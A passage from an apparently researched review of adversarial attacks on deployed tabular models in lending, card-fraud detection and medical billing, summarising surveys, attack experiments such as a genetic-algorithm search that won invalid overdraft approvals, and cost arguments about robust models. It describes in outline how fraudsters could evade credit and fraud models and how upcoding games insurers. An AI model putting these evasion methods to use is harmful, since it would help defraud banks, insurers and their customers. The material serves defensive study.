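| Why do you consider the threat minor? | A specific obstacle, such as checking income with the employer | No reason, or a mistaken belief about access |

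Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 respondents in 2023 how likely they were to notice an attack. The group judged the answers uninformative and left them out of the analysis because they were spread evenly around 50 on a scale up to 100, which may mean that respondents had no idea.

The 2022 survey has some evidence on the third question. The most common reasons for dismissing evasion were that an attacker couldn't reach the inputs (11 answers), that the attack didn't apply to the respondent's use of AI (10), and that nobody would have a motive (7). Some of these reasons are probably right, but a specific reason can still be wrong, as it was for the participant in the interviews by Mink and colleagues who thought an attacker needed internal access. Someone would have to inspect the systems to find out how often such answers are correct.

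Practitioners who knew the field were also more concerned about attacks. In the 2022 survey, the 40 respondents who had studied adversarial machine learning rated evasion as more relevant than the other 99 did. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that concern was linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning, though it surveyed only 12 people. These results fit the idea that less concerned practitioners had not looked for attacks, but people who already worry about attacks may be more likely to study them. The better-informed group in 2022 also reported no more incidents than the rest. If many attacks went unnoticed because staff knew little about them, informed staff would probably report more, although they may understand attacks without monitoring for them.

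The interviews make it likely that many companies haven't looked into the risk, but the surveys can't establish how large it is. They also don't show that demand for defences is weaker for tables than for images. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between the type of data people used and their answers about attacks, but their survey had no separate option for tables, so it could easily have missed a difference.

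## Deployed credit, fraud and healthcare systems: real attacks and private data

Most public evidence about deployed tabular models comes from companies that attacked their own systems or let researchers do so. Outsiders normally see the outcome but not the model's score. A loan applicant learns whether the lender approved the loan, a fraudster whether the payment went through, and a hospital how much the insurer paid.

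### Overdrafts at a Luxembourg bank

When a customer of the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas makes a payment larger than the account balance, a model automatically approves the overdraft if it classifies the request as safe. Otherwise it refers the request to an employee, who can overrule the model. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, including a co-author at the bank, attacked this model in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020). By then the model had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. It is a random forest of 500 trees, and it classified about 80% of the requests in the test data correctly.

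Each request is a row of 46 columns from about a dozen sources. The group let the attacker change 16 of the columns and treated the other 30 as fixed. A customer can't alter a risk rating that the bank assigns, or a total that covers past transactions. These examples are stand-ins, because a confidentiality agreement prevented the group from naming the real columns.

Existing attacks often changed the model's answer, but never with a row that obeyed the bank's rules.

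| Attack | Changed the model's answer | Changed it with a valid row |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier attack on decision trees | 74.9% | 0% |
| PGD, using a neural network as a substitute | 17.3% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, using the same substitute | 80.0% | 0% |
| CoEvA2 | 27.1% | 17.2% |

CoEvA2, the group's own attack, is a genetic algorithm and a forerunner of MOEVA. It starts with 40 random variants of a rejected request, then combines and mutates the better ones for 10,000 generations. Lower values of this sum are better:

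2·p(x) + ‖x − x₀‖₂ + 100/amount + 1,000·penalty.

Here p(x) is the model's probability that the request deserves rejection, x₀ is the original row, amount is the size of the overdraft, and the penalty measures how far the row is from obeying the rules. The penalty has the largest weight, so valid rows are the first priority. The amount has the next largest, which favors big overdrafts. When the group removed the term for the amount, the attack still found valid rows that the model misclassified, but none of them was for an overdraft of more than 1,000 currency units.

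With all four terms, CoEvA2 obtained an overdraft above that amount for 8.45% of 4,000 rejected requests. Ghamizi and colleagues ran the attack on past requests, so the bank paid out no money. If it had, much of the money might have been repaid late or never, because the model had been right to reject the original requests. They did not estimate how much the bank would have lost.

Access to the model was a bigger obstacle than computing power. All 4,000 searches took about 24 days on six processor cores, or less than nine minutes each. But each search tests up to 400,000 rows and reads the model's probability for every one, which no customer could do. The result is therefore better evidence of what someone with a copy of the model could achieve than of what an ordinary customer could.

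The group then used 4,000 of the altered rows for adversarial training. CoEvA2 failed on all of the next 4,000 requests. This is encouraging, but the group did not report whether other attacks still worked or how accurate the new model was on ordinary requests.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, tried to express the damage in money using a credit-default dataset. The attack knew the inside of a small neural network and could move each standardised column by 0.05. It raised expected loss by about 5%, where the expected loss on a loan is

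probability of default × share of the debt lost × amount owed.

This figure doesn't describe a realistic fraud, because the attack pushed every row towards a wrong answer. Besides making risky borrowers look reliable, it made reliable ones look risky, which no applicant wants. If the probability of default in the formula is the model's own estimate, expected loss can also rise without any more borrowers defaulting.

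### Card payments and fraud

Fraud leaves more evidence than bad lending because cardholders dispute payments they didn't make. A dispute shows that the model missed a fraud, but not whether the fraudster designed the payment to evade the model.

Cartella and colleagues at Sony tested a fraud detection system in live use. They altered 44 fraudulent transactions using a substitute model and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction and accepted six automatically, bypassing the human check. The acceptance rate was 13.6%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 27%. The group withheld all other details of the system because of the economic danger of revealing its weaknesses. Their attacker had the training data, which an outside criminal would probably lack.

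The detailed results come from the German Credit data, with rejected applications standing in for fraud. An XGBoost model rejected any application with a risk score above 0.192. Three standard attacks failed until the group built this threshold into them. Each then succeeded on all 82 applications that the model had correctly rejected. At that stage up to 87% of the values were unrealistic, so the group added rules for column types and later barred changes to columns such as age.

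The group weighted the columns, as Ballet and colleagues had done, to hide the changes from investigators. It assumed that an investigator would check ten of the 20 columns, but did not ask real investigators what they check. With the weighting, one attack altered 214 of the checked fields across all applications, down from 592 without it. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127.

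Editing a finished row of data does not imitate card fraud well, because many columns summarise other payments. Suppose one column counts a card's transactions in the last 24 hours. To raise that count from 5 to 12, a fraudster would have to make seven more transactions, each of which would also change other totals. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method used at the fraud detection company Feedzai, which changes only what a fraudster controls and then updates the engineered features to match.

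Some updates are exact: if a card has spent 1,200 dollars in the last hour, including the current payment of 100, cutting that payment to 50 makes the total 1,150. The update is harder when a payment moves to another time, because the set of earlier payments in the window changes. The method looks up the average total at the new time for a busy shop, and uses a separate model to predict the new values for a single card, which has few payments.

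The group interviewed fraud experts to put a rough price on each change, on a scale where making all the changes costs 100.

| Change by the fraudster | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | Up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | Up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

During adversarial training, the method searches for changes to fraudulent payments that lower the risk score without exceeding a cost limit. It recalculates the engineered features to reflect each change, then updates the gradient-boosted tree model.

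Melo and colleagues tested the method on about 34 million online payments from a payment network, with some 250 engineered features. Even an attack that guessed at random, with 500 tries per payment, got between 20% and 80% of the frauds past the original model, depending on the cost limit. They measured performance by how well the model ranked fraud above legitimate payments when it could flag at most 1% of the legitimate ones. A moderate attack lowered the original model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive attacks made it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

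These attacks are still simulated, and their prices are estimated. The group writes that it would like to test the method on data known to have been changed by a real adversary. The payment data are private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment on them.

### Medical bills and patient records

In healthcare, people have long manipulated the rows that determine payment. American hospitals and doctors send insurers detailed codes for diagnoses and treatments. These codes often determine how much the insurer pays, and choosing codes that bring in more money is called upcoding. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), describe upcoding as arguably already an adversarial attack on the algorithms that set reimbursements. Finlayson told Axios, in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), that the question is one of incentives,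 since the person submitting data may want something different from the system's owner.

*Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* cites estimates that fraud takes 3% to 10% of US healthcare spending, or roughly $100 billion to $400 billion in 2019. These totals include other kinds of fraud, such as kickbacks, so they don't show how much money is lost to upcoding. The same paper cites a survey of 26 studies that use machine learning to detect upcoding. These studies are a substantial literature on manipulated tables, but detecting past fraud is a different task from testing how easily a provider could evade the detector.

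Providers have better access to the target than loan applicants do. A hospital routinely submits many claims and sees what the insurer pays for each, so it can learn which codes pay well without arousing suspicion. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a provider could also combine codes that are each truthful but together produce an unusually high payment.

Whether this counts as an attack depends on what the correct payment is. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, notes that the US Medicare agency deliberately pays more for some combinations of conditions, such as diabetes with congestive heart failure, because those patients cost more to treat. The higher payment is the correct output if the patient has both conditions, but coding a condition the patient never had is fraud. Many cases fall between these two. One definition Dowd quotes covers any code more complex than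 the provider would choose if complexity didn't affect payment. Applying that definition requires knowing what the provider would have done under a different payment system.

Finlayson and colleagues discuss billing, the best tabular example in their paper, but do not test it. Their experiments attacked image classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, and they say they chose these tasks partly because public data were available. This is direct evidence, though from a single paper, that access to data can steer research on a tabular problem towards images.

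A shorter version of the argument appeared in *Science* in 2019. According to AuntMinnie's report on that article, *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?*, nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack on medical AI, but cruder manipulation of bills was extremely common. The lead author's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) answers "Nowhere close!" to the question of whether such attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare.

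Newer experiments on patient records, such as the intensive-care tests in *Tabular Bench*, mostly concern clinical predictions, not bills. Those tests make dying patients look likely to survive, but a hospital might have more reason to make patients look sicker on admission. That would improve its record if regulators compare its deaths with the number a model predicts. An experiment on that threat would resemble upcoding much more closely.

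### Why the evidence stays private

A company that publishes a successful attack on its own model shows criminals where the model is weak. Both industry studies that tested a working system withheld its columns, either for this reason or because a contract required it. Ghamizi and colleagues write that a check of the bank's historical data "revealed remarkable results for the last year", but they do not report those results. Publishing losses could also alarm customers and regulators.

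Privacy law adds restrictions for patient records. EU law gives health data special protection. In the United States, a hospital can release records without patients' consent if it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including exact dates. Removing dates also removes information that an attack may depend on, such as the time between two claims.

Public fraud data often hide the meaning of columns. One widely used table of European card payments from 2013 gives the time and amount of each payment but replaces the other inputs with 28 principal components, each a weighted sum of the original columns:

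zₖ = Σ wₖⱼ xⱼ.

If a fraudster changes one real field xⱼ, every component with a non-zero weight for that field changes too. The weights are secret, so a researcher who changes z₃ alone can't tell whether any real payment could produce the new row. In the IEEE-CIS data, which come from online payments and which Cartella and colleagues also used, the engineered columns are labelled only V1 to V339. A model can learn from these columns, but nobody outside the company can write rules for them or estimate how hard they are to change.

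Even readable public tables seldom include the information needed to judge an attack, such as failed attempts, the raw fields behind engineered columns, or what an investigator checked. Synthetic data solve only part of this problem. In 2022 Feedzai researchers released the Bank Account Fraud data, mainly for testing fairness and the effects of changes over time. The data consist of six tables, each with one million artificial applications generated by a model trained on real ones. One column counts recent applications from the same postcode, but there is no postcode column, so a researcher who simulates a change of address can't update the count the way Melo and colleagues update card totals.

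Secrecy explains the lack of evidence about deployed systems better than it explains the lack of papers, because researchers could use public loan data in place of private data. For example, Ghamizi and colleagues published their code with Lending Club loans in place of the bank's data.

### The case that few companies need robust models

Some researchers think that the lack of reported attacks reflects a lack of demand. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include a member of Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook stops spam in four layers:

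1. Automation: is a program performing the action?
2. Access: is the account fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave unlike a normal user, for example by acting too fast?
4. Application: does the post itself contain forbidden content?

A spammer has to get past all four layers, and a blocked one can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may also respond in different ways, by banning the account, removing the post, asking for proof that the user is human, or waiting. This makes it hard to run an attack that learns from thousands of responses.

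The deep networks that researchers usually attack are in the system's last layer, where they process images and text. The earlier layers examine things like the speed and mix of an account's actions, which would naturally form the columns of a table, though Apruzzese and colleagues do not describe the inputs in enough detail to confirm this. If the earlier layers do use tabular models, a spammer may have to evade them before reaching the kind of model that most research covers.

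The group also looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages. A commercial detector had marked 9,174 pages from July 2022 as uncertain, and two researchers went through about half of them until they had 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Criminals had altered the style of the company name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On other pages, they had removed the company name or logo. None of these changes requires a gradient, though the group says it can't rule out that someone used one.

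These pages are only indirect evidence about tables, because the detector was a set of image classifiers. A phisher can look at a page and guess what might confuse software that recognizes logos, but a fraudster can't see a bank's engineered features this way and might need more trial and error or an insider's help. The random search by Melo and colleagues suggests that simple changes can work on tables too, but it relied on hundreds of attempts per payment without penalty.

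The sample also misses the most successful attacks. It contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it excludes any page classified as harmless with high confidence.

An evasion contest from 2021 suggests that expertise can replace many of those attempts. Contestants edited the HTML of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded in every case. One of them probably used automation and made 9,982 queries. The winners relied on detailed knowledge of HTML and needed 320. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that query counts alone don't measure the human work involved. This also applies to tabular data, where someone who knows how a lender checks applications might need far fewer attempts than a genetic algorithm.

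Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the question of demand into a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model makes only its usual share of errors on attacks. The expected costs per input are then:

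ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)(1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

If both kinds of error cost the same, this is pA. If accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%. The extra computation for robust training raises that threshold. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should first try cheaper measures, such as requiring a verified account, retraining regularly and checking a random sample of decisions by hand.

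The result depends heavily on the cost ratio. If an error caused by an attacker costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss in the same example rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 percentage points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be large in lending, where an honest borrower may return money paid by mistake but a criminal may move it abroad. They call banks a special case because the rewards make attacks a continuous threat. They write that hospitals do not yet seem to suffer from such attacks, since ransomware pays criminals better for less effort.

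The Feedzai results allow a rough version of this calculation for card fraud. Adversarial training lowered performance by 4% to 7% but avoided a drop of about 30% under a moderate attack. If the retrained model performed as well under attack as without one, the training would improve overall performance once about 13% to 23% of fraud attempts used such an attack. The real threshold would be somewhat higher because the retrained model also loses some performance under attack. No public figure shows whether the actual share of such attempts is above or below it.

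The paper only weakly supports the idea that nobody needs research on tabular data, because finance is one of its exceptions and none of its eight case studies concerns a model for credit, card payments or patient records.

### Unrecorded attacks and cheaper ones

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database with more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". As with the practitioner surveys, these numbers may be low because attacks are rare, because they go undetected, or both. Companies may also keep incidents secret.

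Ordinary errors can easily hide attacks on tabular models. The overdraft model in Luxembourg was wrong on about 20% of its 125,000 test requests, or about 25,000 times. If attacks had caused 100 of those errors, they would have accounted for 0.4% of them, and each would have looked like another customer who failed to repay. The checks that Raff and colleagues recommend could put an upper limit on how common attacks are. If reviewers found no attacks in 3,000 randomly chosen decisions, the company could be about 95% confident that attacks made up less than 0.1% of all decisions, provided that the reviewers could recognise an attack.

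Attacks may also become cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not the optimisation. Software that automated this engineering would weaken the economic argument against robust models. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in. But automation also helps defenders, and Facebook's first layer of defence exists to catch automation.

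Reporting from 2026 does not settle the matter. *The AI Arms Race in Payment Fraud* (Munk, 2026), an American Banker article from June, reports experts' views on where banks fall short against AI-driven crime. But such crime can happen without an attack on a model. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to persuade a customer to send money, the bank's fraud model may receive an ordinary payment. Evidence of evasion might be a run of nearly identical payments that change one field at a time until one goes through. A bank could search its records for that pattern, but outsiders can't.
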